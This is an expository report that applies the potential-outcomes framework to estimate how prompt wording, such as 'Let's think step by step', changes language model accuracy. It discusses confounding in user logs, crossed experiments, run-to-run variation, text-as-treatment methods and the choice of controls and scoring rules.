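# Estimating the Average Causal Effect of Prompt Wording on Language Model Accuracy

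## Instructions as treatments: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that continues the text it receives, called the prompt, and small changes in the prompt can change whether its answers are right. The average causal effect of prompt wording is the difference in accuracy that one wording makes compared with another, averaged over a stated set of questions. Researchers borrow the method from medical trials, where some patients receive a drug and others do not, so that analysts can estimate the average change in health that the drug causes. Here, the instruction, which is the part of the prompt whose wording varies, takes the place of the drug, and a question with a known correct answer takes the place of the patient.

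In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, how many blue golf balls there are among a juggler's 16 balls if half are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue. When the reply had to continue from "The answer (arabic numerals) is", the model wrote 8, which is wrong. When it had to continue from "Let's think step by step", the model wrote out both steps and reached the correct answer, 4. The same change in wording raised the accuracy of a later model in the GPT-3 family from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

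### Units, outcomes and effects

*For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (Rubin, 2008) defines a unit as a physical object at a particular place and time, such as a patient on a given day. In this report, a unit is one question put to one fixed version of a model. The treatment, T = 1, is the prompt with "Let's think step by step". The control, T = 0, is the baseline prompt, which here ends by asking for the number. The outcome Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

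Every question then has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score it would get under the treatment prompt and Y(0) the score it would get under the control prompt, whichever prompt anyone actually uses. For question i the individual effect is

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

For the juggler question this is 1 − 0 = +1. It can also be −1, as in Kojima and colleagues' multiple-choice question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be. Without the instruction, the model correctly chose a child's room. With the instruction, it reasoned that a child's room is likely to be in a house, and chose "house".

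The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean of the individual effects over a population of questions:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

When answers are scored right or wrong, the ATE is the share of questions the model gets right only with the wording, minus the share it gets right only without the wording. An ATE of zero can therefore mean that the wording changed no scores, or that it turned a fifth of the answers from wrong to right and another fifth from right to wrong.

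On MultiArith the ATE was 78.7 − 17.7 = 61.0 percentage points. That number belongs to MultiArith and to that model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the same instruction took the same model from 68.8% to 64.6%, a loss of 4.2 points. An analyst who pooled the two sets would get an average that depends mostly on how many questions came from each. Hence the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, which is the same mean within a group of questions that share measured characteristics X:

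CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

The characteristics in X (topic, length, number of arithmetic steps) are covariates. A variable passes Rubin's test for a covariate if it has the same value whichever treatment the unit receives. Question length passes, but answer length fails because telling a model to reason step by step makes its answers longer. Answer length is a mediator, which means that the wording changes it and it in turn changes accuracy. Including a mediator in X is a common mistake. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in medical data this shrinks the estimate, because it leaves out the part of the treatment's effect that occurs through the mediator.

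### Why a raw comparison can mislead

Suppose each question gets asked only once. The score on record is then

Y = T·Y(1) + (1 − T)·Y(0),

which is one potential outcome and never both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this the name it still has, the fundamental problem of causal inference. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes it as a logical limit and not merely a statistical one: a bigger trial brings in more patients, but it never supplies the outcome that a treated patient would have had untreated. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2017) puts the same point as a matter of missing data, since half the table of potential outcomes is blank.

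The obvious way round the blanks is to compare accuracy among questions asked with the instruction and accuracy among questions asked without it:

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0].

If a coin toss decided which prompt each question got, this difference equals the ATE. Among treated questions the recorded score is Y(1), so E[Y | T = 1] = E[Y(1) | T = 1]. Because the coin toss does not depend on the questions, the treated ones are a random sample of all of them, so E[Y(1) | T = 1] = E[Y(1)]. The same reasoning for the control questions gives E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(0)], and subtracting gives the ATE. In any single experiment the two groups will still differ by chance, in unmeasured characteristics as well as those in X, but these differences do not systematically favour either wording.

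Without the coin, the second step fails. Adding and subtracting E[Y(0) | T = 1] shows what the raw difference then contains:

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1] + { E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0] }.

The first term on the right is the average effect of the instruction among the questions that received it. The term in braces is the gap in accuracy that the two groups would have shown if every question had received the control prompt, so it does not depend on the instruction's effect.

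That gap can be large enough to reverse the sign. In an invented log of 1,000 questions, half are easy and half are hard. The instruction raises accuracy by exactly 10 points on both kinds, from 80% to 90% on easy questions and from 20% to 30% on hard ones. But users mostly add it when a question looks hard.

| Questions | Asked with the instruction | Of these, correct | Asked without it | Of these, correct |
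|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| 500 hard | 400 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 340 (68%) |

The raw difference is −26 points for an instruction whose true effect is +10. The term in braces accounts for all of the error, because under the control prompt the treated group would have scored 32% and the untreated group 68%, a gap of −36 points. Difficulty is a confounder here because it affects both which wording a question gets and whether the answer is correct. The bias can also inflate a prompt's apparent effect. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* that prompts tried mostly on easy queries look better than they are, and they object to systems that learn to rate prompts from such records.

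So replacing the ATE with the raw difference needs a reason each time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Causal Abilities in Large Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, make this replacement in a single line when they define their target, and introduce covariates only afterwards.

### Three assumptions

In the invented log the repair is easy. Compare like with like: 90% against 80% among easy questions, 30% against 20% among hard ones, then average the two differences over the population. In symbols,

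ATE = E over X of { E[Y | T = 1, X] − E[Y | T = 0, X] }.

This recovers the +10. It works under three assumptions, which Wang and colleagues take over from earlier work on causal inference with language.

**No unmeasured confounding**, also called ignorability, holds when the choice of wording is independent of the potential outcomes given the covariates: T ⊥ (Y(1), Y(0)) | X. *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) notes that random assignment guarantees this by design. It may well fail in logged data, where users or software chose the prompt. Suppose the log above recorded each question's topic and length but not its difficulty, which users could see when they chose a prompt. Comparing questions of the same topic and length would then leave much of the bias in place. The analyst could not detect this from the log, because checking would require the missing difficulty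 variable.

**Overlap**, or positivity, holds when every kind of question could have received either wording: 0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x in the population, where P(T = 1 | X = x) is the propensity score. If a tutoring product appends "Let's think step by step" to every mathematics question and to nothing else, the mathematics questions have no control group, and any effect estimated for them relies on extrapolation from other subjects, such as history and grammar. Analysts can partly check overlap by fitting a model that predicts the treatment from the covariates, as Tjandra and colleagues describe. Very accurate predictions indicate poor overlap, because they mean the covariates nearly determine which treatment a unit received.

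**Consistency** holds when the treatment label refers to one well-defined wording, so that the recorded score Y equals the potential outcome Y(t) whenever T = t. A label such as "contains a reasoning instruction" violates this condition because it covers many wordings. Kojima and colleagues tried nine sentences that encourage reasoning on the same MultiArith questions. Accuracy was 78.7% with "Let's think step by step.", 57.5% with "Let's think", and 45.7% with "The answer is after the proof." If a log records all nine as T = 1, there is no single Y(1), and the estimate will depend on how often users chose each sentence.

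The control can have hidden versions too. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) studied the usual baseline for step-by-step prompting, a request for the final answer alone. Many models wrote out their reasoning anyway. For one commercial flagship model on competition mathematics, step-by-step prompting gained 2.7 points over that baseline, but 16.0 points over one in which the experimenters began the answer themselves and cut the model off a few words later. Whether this violates consistency depends on how T = 0 is defined. The treatment is well defined, with an effect of 2.7 points, if T = 0 means "the prompt contained this request". But if it means "the model answered without reasoning", the label covers responses both with and without reasoning.

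Statisticians often combine consistency with a second condition, no interference, which means that one unit's treatment must not affect another unit's outcome. The standard medical example is infection control, where treating one patient protects another. With prompts, interference can occur when questions share a conversation, because an earlier question and its worked solution can influence the next answer if they are still in the text the model receives.

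### Asking the same question twice

A patient who has taken the drug cannot go back and not take it. An experimenter can come close to undoing a treatment with a language model in ordinary use, because answering a question does not change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The experimenter can ask the juggler question with the instruction in one fresh session and without it in another, and fill in both columns of the table. Data in which every question is asked with every prompt are called crossed data.

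In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo play respondents to a Bank of England survey on inflation, giving it each real respondent's age, income, region and other characteristics. The treatment was a few lines of recent price figures, including food inflation of 17% and energy inflation of about 88%. Every simulated respondent answered both with and without the figures. With the model's randomness set to zero, adding the figures raised average perceived inflation from 3.18% to 10.76%, an effect of 7.58 percentage points. They wrote that their analysis need not rely on the potential-outcomes framework, since "we are always able to observe the same subject under any treatment state".

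The second half of that claim is right and important, but the first half is overstated. Anesti and colleagues still use the framework, since the formulas they go on to write are the individual effect and the ATE with the model's output in place of Y. When every question gets both wordings, the table has no blanks, and no property of a question can influence which wording it got. We therefore no longer need to assume ignorability and overlap. We still need to assume consistency, because rerunning a vague treatment does not make it less vague.

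They add two cautions. The average still depends on the sample behind it, which for prompts means the choice of questions. A simulated respondent also may not behave like a human one, and in their study the individual simulated answers barely correlated with those of the real people. This second caution matters a good deal for survey research, but it doesn't apply when the model is itself the subject of the study, as it is when the outcome is the model's own accuracy.

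The second run may also not involve the same unit, because Rubin's unit exists at a point in time and the models that companies serve over the internet change. When the prompt contained no price figures, the inflation rate in the answers of successive OpenAI models rose by about 3 points for each year of release date. An analyst who collected treated answers in spring and control answers in autumn, from whatever version was then available, could mistake the effect of an update for an effect of wording. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) avoids this by classifying each prompt as polite or not, rewriting it in the opposite tone, and sending both versions to GPT-4-Turbo at the same moment. The outcome was the length of the reply, but the design would work just as well for accuracy, provided the rewriting changed only the tone.

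### When answers vary from run to run

Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. Each question then has one answer per prompt, so Y(1) and Y(0) are fixed numbers. The potential outcomes are also fixed in the oldest version of the framework, where only the assignment of treatments is random (*A paradox from randomization-based causal inference*, 2014).

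Most models in use today sample their words, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The potential outcome is therefore naturally defined as a probability, pᵢ(t), the chance that the model answers question i correctly under wording t. The individual effect is then pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0), and the ATE is the mean of these effects. We can't observe pᵢ(t) directly, but we can estimate it by the share of correct answers in R separate runs, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/R). For a question the model gets right half the time, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 5 with 100.

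A single run under each wording is unreliable for judging individual questions. If p = 0.5 under both wordings, the wording has no effect, yet one run of each will show a "rescue" a quarter of the time and a "spoiling" another quarter. These chance differences cancel out when averaged over many questions, so one run per wording can give a sound estimate of the ATE but provides very little information about which questions the wording helps.

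The value of p can vary sharply between questions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, treat failure on a question as a random variable and estimate its probability from repeated generations. One of their templates is based on the juggler problem, with the numbers and names left open. In one version there are 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue, so there are 24 blue golf balls. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, answered 12. About 82% of the model's failures on this template came from versions with the fraction 2/7, and the errors recurred across generations. A low p of this kind is a property of the question, so more runs will only confirm it.

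### When observational methods are still wanted

There seems little reason to adjust for confounders when the prompts can be rerun, but often they can't be. A company may hold a year of customers' prompts to a model that its supplier has since withdrawn, or the outcome may be a rating that a customer gave once and will not give again. To estimate effects from such logs, an analyst needs assumptions, usually the three above. Other methods rest on different assumptions. For example, an instrumental variable, as Cinelli and colleagues explain, affects the treatment but has no direct effect on the outcome, and it can help even when a confounder is unmeasured.

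Researchers most often cite cost as the reason to avoid randomised experiments. Wang and colleagues call large ones on language models inconvenient and costly to replicate. This is not very persuasive for two wordings, because a thousand questions take only two thousand calls to the model, but it becomes more so as the number of wordings grows. A thousand candidate instructions on the same questions take a million calls, and ten runs of each take ten million. Chen and colleagues also want to pick a wording for each new query, including wordings that no one has tried, so they estimate effects from past data and use the estimates to score candidates without calling the model.

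### Origins

Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923 for agricultural field trials, and Rubin extended them to non-randomised data in 1974. Holland's 1986 article named the result the Rubin causal model. Wang and colleagues trace work on text as a treatment to studies from 2018 onward, some of which reduced a text to wording features (scored properties such as tone or clarity) while others extracted hidden properties during estimation. Studies of prompts followed. *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists three from 2023 that altered one component of a prompt at a time to see what it contributed. Galeras, a benchmark for models that write code, brought propensity scores to this work. Wang and colleagues' method, Self-Causal Instruction Enhancement (SCIE), estimated the effects of wording features in 2024, and Chen and colleagues'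 Causal Prompt Optimization estimated question-specific effects in February 2026. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, from May 2026, analyses individual edits to a prompt.

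## Choosing the treatment, the control and the outcome

"Let's think step by step" is easy to use as a treatment because it is a fixed string, so everyone who adds it after a question applies the same treatment. But people who write prompts often want to know something broader, such as whether clear instructions work better than vague ones, and many different wordings could count as clear. Before estimating an effect, the analyst has to define T = 1, T = 0 and what counts as a good answer.

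### Four ways to define the treatment

An exact string satisfies consistency almost automatically, since it has only one version. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, nevertheless reject exact texts as treatments. Their running example is an instructor who wants a course description that will attract more students. Almost no description in a university catalogue occurs twice, so the records can't be used to estimate the effect of a single description. Such an estimate would also be of little use, because nobody wants every course to have the same description.

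Only half of this applies to prompts. Exact prompts may seldom recur in logged data either, but an experimenter can use one instruction with a thousand questions, and a company may well want one instruction for everything. The main drawback of defining the treatment as an exact string is that its effect is a poor guide to the effects of similar strings. Kojima and colleagues' prompt "Let's think step by step" scored 21 points lower on the same questions when shortened to "Let's think".

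Many prompts can share a wording feature such as clarity or tone, so a finding about the feature could apply to prompts that nobody has tried. Wang and colleagues use eight such features as treatments, including directness and clarity. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* uses GPT-4o to score prompts from 1 to 10 on twelve features, and defines clarity as the precision of the task specification. But a writer can make a task more precise by naming the units of the answer, splitting a long sentence or removing an ambiguous pronoun. These edits are hidden versions of the treatment, like the nine reasoning sentences that Kojima and colleagues tried, and consistency fails if they affect accuracy differently.

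One repair is to make the mix of versions part of the definition. If v stands for a version, the average score under the treatment is

Σᵥ P(v | T = 1) · E[Y(v)],

which is a definite number once the proportions P(v | T = 1) are fixed. It also shows how much they matter. On MultiArith, a half-and-half mix of "Let's think step by step" and "Let's think" gives an accuracy of 68.1%, and a nine-to-one mix gives 76.6%, although neither sentence has become any more effective.

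A treatment defined by a scored feature also depends on how the feature is scored. *Why Prompt Optimization Works* checks GPT-4o's scores against simple counts from the text, and only 7 of the 19 expected correlations appear, even at a lenient threshold of 0.10. One of the twelve features is "extraneous load", meaning redundant or irrelevant information, and its automatic proxy is word count. On sequential reasoning tasks, accuracy gains were 6.0 points lower for revisions that raised extraneous load than for other revisions, but 9.7 points higher for revisions that raised the word count. The paper treats these results as agreeing, but they have opposite signs, so the two measures can't be interchangeable versions of one treatment.

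The same paper uses an edit as its treatment. It collects pairs of consecutive prompts from prompt optimizers, which are programs that repeatedly revise a prompt and test the result. T = 1 if a revision raised the feature's score, and T = 0 otherwise. This is close to what a prompt writer does, and comparing each prompt with its predecessor removes whatever the two have in common. But the effect then depends on the starting prompt, so adding "show your working" should do little for a prompt that already asks for it.

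The last option is a position in an embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Chen and colleagues compress each prompt's embedding to a few coordinates and treat those as the treatment. Every new prompt has coordinates, so the fitted model can predict its effect without anyone naming a feature first. But the coordinates are hard to interpret. When Chen and colleagues compared them with seven named design patterns, such as strict constraints, the largest correlation they single out was 0.179. They call it strong, but it explains about 3% of the variance. A writer also can't simply move a prompt along one coordinate because, as Wibisono and Wang point out, an arbitrary point in the space may not correspond to any coherent text.

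### Bundled changes and added content

Making an instruction clearer usually makes it longer and often adds information. Comparing clear instructions with vague ones then estimates the combined effect of clarity, length and added information.

Prompt optimizers tend to change many parts of a prompt at once. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) divides prompts into five sections and counts how many each revision changes. The optimizer changed 4.3 sections on average in its first round and 1.3 in later rounds, when it also received a report on which questions its previous edit had fixed or broken. Researchers can't attribute a gain from the first round to any one section. The later edits make better treatments, though a single section can still change in length, tone and content at once.

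Adjusting for the state of the prompt before the edit doesn't separate the effects of changes made together in that edit. Whether to hold length fixed depends on the question. An analyst could reasonably study the effect of clarity at a given length or the effect of people rewriting instructions to be clearer, and the two effects can differ. In the second case, extra length is a mediator, so the analyst should not hold it fixed.

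Added content is a more serious problem when studying wording. In Chen and colleagues' data-analysis experiments, some prompts describe the dataset, including its column names, data types and extreme values, and others don't. Some also omit constraints that affect the method or the format of the answer. The 160 prompts contain only 10 different instructions, so much of the variation is in how much information they give about the task. This suits Chen and colleagues' aim of finding prompts that work, but the resulting effects can't be attributed to phrasing alone.

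The same is true of *Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Palacio and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Galeras. One of its treatments adds a docstring, a written description of what the code should do.

A rough test is to imagine a competent person answering from each prompt. If they could answer from the treatment prompt but not from the control prompt, the prompts differ in content. Worked examples are a borderline case because they demonstrate a method and a format but usually contain no facts about the new question.

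### Texts as treatments

Crossed data remove the need to assume ignorability and overlap when the treatment and control are two exact strings, but not when the treatment is a feature of the strings, such as clarity. Crossing balances the questions, but the clear instructions in the collection may still be longer or more polite than the vague ones, which would confound the effect of clarity.

Survey researchers face the same difficulty. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) reanalyses an experiment to estimate how a military background affects ratings of congressional candidates. In the experiment, 1,886 people each rated up to four randomly assigned candidate biographies on a scale from 0 to 100. Random assignment balances the readers, but candidates with a military background may also differ from the others in education or family, and their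 biographies may differ in length.

An obvious response is to adjust for the entire text, so that nothing is left out. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, explain why this fails. Suppose the treatment is a polite tone in an email and the outcome is the time until a reply. The text determines whether the email is polite, so

P(T = 1 | full text) = 0 or 1.

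That violates overlap: an analyst who compares emails with identical texts will never find a polite one and a rude one to compare.

Gui and Veitch model the text as three parts: one that depends only on the treatment (such as the word "please"), one that depends only on other properties such as topic, and one that depends on both. Adjusting for the last two while discarding the first can restore overlap. This approach estimates a controlled direct effect, which is the change in outcome from switching the treatment while the other two parts stay the same. The estimate excludes any effect of politeness through the part that depends on both, and it averages over texts that were already polite.

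In practice, nobody can separate a text into these parts. Gui and Veitch prove that two numbers per text are enough for the adjustment, the expected outcome with the treatment and the expected outcome without it. They assume that the text contains all common causes of treatment and outcome, that readers perceive the tone the writer intended, and that overlap holds once the treatment-only part is removed.

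Imai and Nakamura construct the summary differently. They have an open language model write each text, or repeat an existing one word for word, and record the model's internal representation R, the numbers it computes while producing the text. They then look for a "deconfounder" f(R), a smaller summary that keeps the information other than the treatment that matters for the outcome. Adjusting for all of R would destroy overlap again, because R determines the text and the text determines T.

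Several of their assumptions are familiar or easy to arrange. Consistency must hold, the prompts that generate the texts must be random, and the model must turn its representation into text deterministically. The text must also determine both the treatment feature T and the confounding features U. Separability is harder to satisfy. It requires that the outcome depend on the text only through T and U, and that either one can be changed without changing the other. If an analyst defined a clear instruction as one with fewer than twenty words, and length also affected accuracy by itself, separability would fail because no one could compare clear and unclear instructions of the same length.

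From these assumptions Imai and Nakamura first derive overlap, meaning that both values of T can occur at every value of U. They then prove that a suitable f(R) exists and that adjusting for it identifies the average effect:

ATE = E{ E[Y | T = 1, f(R)] − E[Y | T = 0, f(R)] }.

This is the ordinary adjustment formula with f(R) in place of the covariates X. Another theorem gives valid confidence intervals in large samples if the fitted models converge fast enough. They first learn f(R) by predicting the outcome, then use it to estimate the propensity score. A summary also trained to predict the treatment, as in Gui and Veitch's procedure, tends to keep the information that destroys overlap.

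The methods gave very different estimates on the real ratings. Imai and Nakamura estimated that a military background raises a candidate's rating by 4.85 points, with a 95% interval from 1.90 to 8.58. Gui and Veitch's method gave 45.7 points, and an older method that models only the outcome gave −4.28. All 5,291 propensity scores estimated for the older methods were below 0.01 or above 0.99. The true effect is unknown, so 4.85 is not necessarily right just because 45.7 is implausible. Simulations with a known effect are better evidence. In these, Imai and Nakamura's intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time when separability held. Every method, including theirs, did badly when the treatment and the confounder were topics that shared words such as "college" and "senator".

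This approach seems unlikely to work for most current prompt studies. Imai and Nakamura's smallest simulated sample has 1,000 texts. Wang and colleagues' worked example has 90 instructions, and testing each one on a thousand more questions would still leave only 90 texts from which to learn what else varies with clarity.

Wibisono and Wang search for the "maximally influential feature", the one with the largest effect on the outcome among those the analyst allows, instead of choosing a feature in advance. For this they define "turning a feature on" for a graded property, and the definition is useful even without the search. Let f be a text's feature score, such as the share of raters who would call it formal. Turning the feature on means drawing texts with high scores more often than before, and turning it off means drawing them less often, while the rest of the text and the context keep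 their usual distribution.

In an invented example, three equally common instructions have the same content but clarity scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and accuracies of 70%, 60% and 50%. Turning clarity on multiplies each instruction's frequency by its score divided by the average score, 0.6. This gives weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and an average accuracy of 63.3%. Turning clarity off multiplies each frequency by one minus the score, divided by 0.4, and gives an average accuracy of 55.0%. The effect is therefore 8.3 points, much less than the 20 points between the clearest instruction and the vaguest. It describes a shift in which instructions people write, while each instruction's clarity stays the same.

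In general, if π is the average score among texts that share the same context and the same remaining properties, the two average outcomes are

E[f·Y / π] and E[(1 − f)·Y / (1 − π)].

Wibisono and Wang prove that these formulas identify the effect under versions of the three usual assumptions: consistency for each full text, no unmeasured confounding given the context, and overlap, which here means that otherwise alike texts include both higher and lower scores.

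Requiring texts to be otherwise alike is demanding, so Wibisono and Wang add a fourth assumption that lets the analyst hold only the content fixed. Among texts with the same content and context, the average feature score must not depend on the other properties, such as length. This assumption fails if clear instructions are longer than vague ones with the same content. The formulas then still describe a real change in how people write, but Wibisono and Wang call it a "bundled policy" because clarity and length change together.

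Even holding content fixed is difficult with current tools. Wibisono and Wang used two published embeddings, meant to capture style and not content, to predict whether a short review was about food or drink. The predictions were right 97% and 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own method did well on outcomes they constructed to depend only on formality. The feature it found reached a contrast of 1.4, compared with 2.0 for a perfect split by formality and 0.24 for the best split by topic.

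### Rewriting a text and rewriting it back

An experimenter who can create new texts can also take each text and change only the feature of interest. Language models can make these edits easily, but they tend to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) propose a correction in *RATE*. They developed it to learn which attributes of a response affect its score from a reward model, a model whose scores guide a language model's training.

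The procedure starts from a response labelled as having the attribute (W = 1) or lacking it (W = 0).

1. A language model rewrites the response to the opposite value of W, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. The language model rewrites the result back to the original value.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites.
4. The analyst subtracts the score of the W = 0 rewrite from the score of the W = 1 rewrite, and averages over responses.

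Double rewriting compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original response's score. In one test the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. Reber and colleagues added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of", scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some of" and also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. The review was then rewritten to start with "It" again. It still had no typos and still scored −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites was zero, which is the correct effect. Across the test, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero as the share of misspelled words grew, while the estimate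 from single rewrites moved further from zero.

The cancellation needs two assumptions. Write the score as g(W, Z) + h(ξ), where Z is everything that rewriting leaves alone and ξ is everything it may disturb, such as spelling. The difference between the two rewrites is then

g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(ξ₁) − h(ξ₀),

where ξ₁ and ξ₀ are the side effects present in the W = 1 and W = 0 rewrites. If the side effects have the same distribution in both directions, the last two terms cancel on average. That is one assumption. The other is the plus sign itself: the side effects must add the same amount to the score whatever W and Z are.

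The first assumption seems unlikely to hold for clarity. A model has to invent details to make a vague instruction clear, and it deletes details to make a clear instruction vague. Because these side effects are opposite, rewriting twice doesn't separate the effect of clarity from the effect of detail. The second assumption is doubtful when the outcome is accuracy instead of a reward score. Correcting typos may raise accuracy by several points if it starts at 60%, but it can't if accuracy is already 99%.

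Rewriting doesn't eliminate hidden versions of the treatment either. Reber and colleagues note that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification" describe different changes, and they accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable. The rewriting instruction at least records the definition so that others can read it and object. To check whether the rewrites changed the intended attribute, Reber and colleagues read them, which is sensible but subjective.

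### The control prompt

Every effect is relative to a control, which papers often choose with less thought than the treatment. Chen and colleagues use a plain instruction without examples as the control, which for mathematics is "Solve the following math problem." Let μ(t) be the average score under prompt t. The effect of t against a control t₀ is μ(t) − μ(t₀), and replacing t₀ with another control c changes the effect of every prompt by the same amount, μ(t₀) − μ(c). The ranking of prompts therefore doesn't depend on the control, and Chen and colleagues need only the ranking to pick the best prompt. The size of an effect does depend on the control, and its sign can too. On MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" gains 61.0 points over the baseline prompt but 21.2 over "Let's think", and the second figure is the relevant one for a company that already uses "Let's think".

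When the treatment is an edit, readers can easily mistake the control for the unedited prompt. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* compares revisions that raised a feature, such as clarity, with revisions that did not. If clarifying edits raised accuracy by 3 points and all other edits raised it by 5, the estimate for clarity would be −2 points, even though the clarifying edits helped.

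### The outcome measure

The effect also depends on how the same answers are scored. One of Chen and colleagues' data-analysis questions asks for a mean and a standard deviation, and an answer with exactly one of them right scores 0.5. A treatment prompt might get both values right on half of such questions and neither on the rest, while the control gets exactly one right every time. The ATE is then 50 points if only fully correct answers count, and zero with partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring suits someone who needs both values, while someone who will check and repair the answers may prefer partial credit.

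Scoring can also confuse format with correctness. The examples in Chen and colleagues' mathematics prompts put the final answer in a box, but their baseline prompt does not ask for this. A scoring program that accepted only boxed answers would record a gain in accuracy from those examples even if the model's mathematics had not improved.

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues measure how closely generated code resembles a reference solution, using measures that include the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. If the reference is "return a + b", then "return a - b" is one change away and wrong, while "return sum([a, b])" is at least six changes away and correct. Their control prompt is an instruction to complete a Python method, and one of the treatments adds an instruction to return only code. The added instruction could raise similarity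 just by removing explanations around the code, unless the analyst strips them out before scoring. A prompt can therefore raise similarity to the reference while leaving the share of programs that work unchanged or even lowering it.

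## Where prompt data come from and how they mislead

Two analysts with the same treatment, control and scoring rule can still get opposite answers because their data were collected differently. Prompt data come from four main sources: logs of people using a model, the histories of prompt optimizers, benchmark runs that test every prompt on every question, and experiments that assign prompts at random. In each case, it matters who or what chose the wording and whether anything that influenced that choice also affects the score.

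A causal graph helps to check for confounders. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. The arrow from wording to correctness represents the effect of interest. A confounder has arrows to both wording and correctness, which creates a correlation between them even if wording has no effect on correctness.

### The easy and the hard questions

In the earlier invented log, the instruction raised accuracy equally on easy and hard questions. Suppose instead that a step-by-step instruction raises accuracy more on hard questions, and that users again add it mostly to those.

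| Questions | Asked with the instruction | Of these, correct | Asked without it | Of these, correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) | +5 |
| 500 hard | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) | +10 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 335 (67%) | 500 | 410 (82%) | −15 |

The raw difference is 67 − 82 = −15 points. With difficulty held fixed, the instruction raises accuracy by 5 points on easy questions and 10 on hard ones. Each kind makes up half the population, so the ATE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = +7.5 points.

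In the graph, difficulty has an arrow to wording and an arrow to correctness. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting bias. With T for the wording and D for difficulty, it is

raw difference = effect + [Cov(T, D) / Var(T)] × (change in accuracy per unit of D).

If D is 1 for hard questions and 0 for easy ones, the ratio in brackets is the share of hard questions among those asked with the instruction minus the share among the rest, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Accuracy is 35 points lower on hard questions than on easy ones with the instruction and 40 points lower without it, an average of 37.5. The bias is therefore 0.6 × (−37.5) = −22.5 points, and adding it to the true average effect of 7.5 gives the raw difference of −15. The bias goes the other way in the paper's own example, which is whether using a mathematical concept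 helps to solve a problem. Solvers use the concept less on hard problems, so the raw comparison makes it look more helpful than it is.

Because the effect differs between the two kinds of question, the average depends on which questions are included. It is +7.5 points across all questions, but 9 points among those that received the instruction, because most of them are hard, and 6 points among the others. The 9-point average is relevant to a company considering removing the instruction where people now use it, and the 6-point average to one considering adding it everywhere else.

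All of this depends on an accurate record of difficulty. Suppose the log's difficulty label is wrong for a fifth of the questions, regardless of prompt or score. Comparing questions with the same label then gives an estimate of about −9 points, which still has the wrong sign.

### User logs

WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their transcripts. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), its largest release runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and covers OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to o1. It records the time of every reply and the user's hashed IP address. It has no user ratings, and the public version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic.

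Users chose the wording, and their choices reflected their own skill as well as the difficulty of the task. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users of its model Claude attempt higher-value tasks and also get successful responses more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports a raw gap in success of about 5 percentage points. The gap falls to 3 points after adjustment for the task and rises to about 4 after further adjustment for model, use case and country. Claude judged success by reading the transcripts.

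A user's skill affects how they word prompts, but it confounds the estimate only if it also affects correctness by some other route. It probably does, since a skilled user may attach the right file or split a large job into parts. An analyst who attributes the whole difference in accuracy to wording would be including the effects of those habits. Linking conversations by IP address shows roughly how long a person has used the service, but it doesn't measure their skill.

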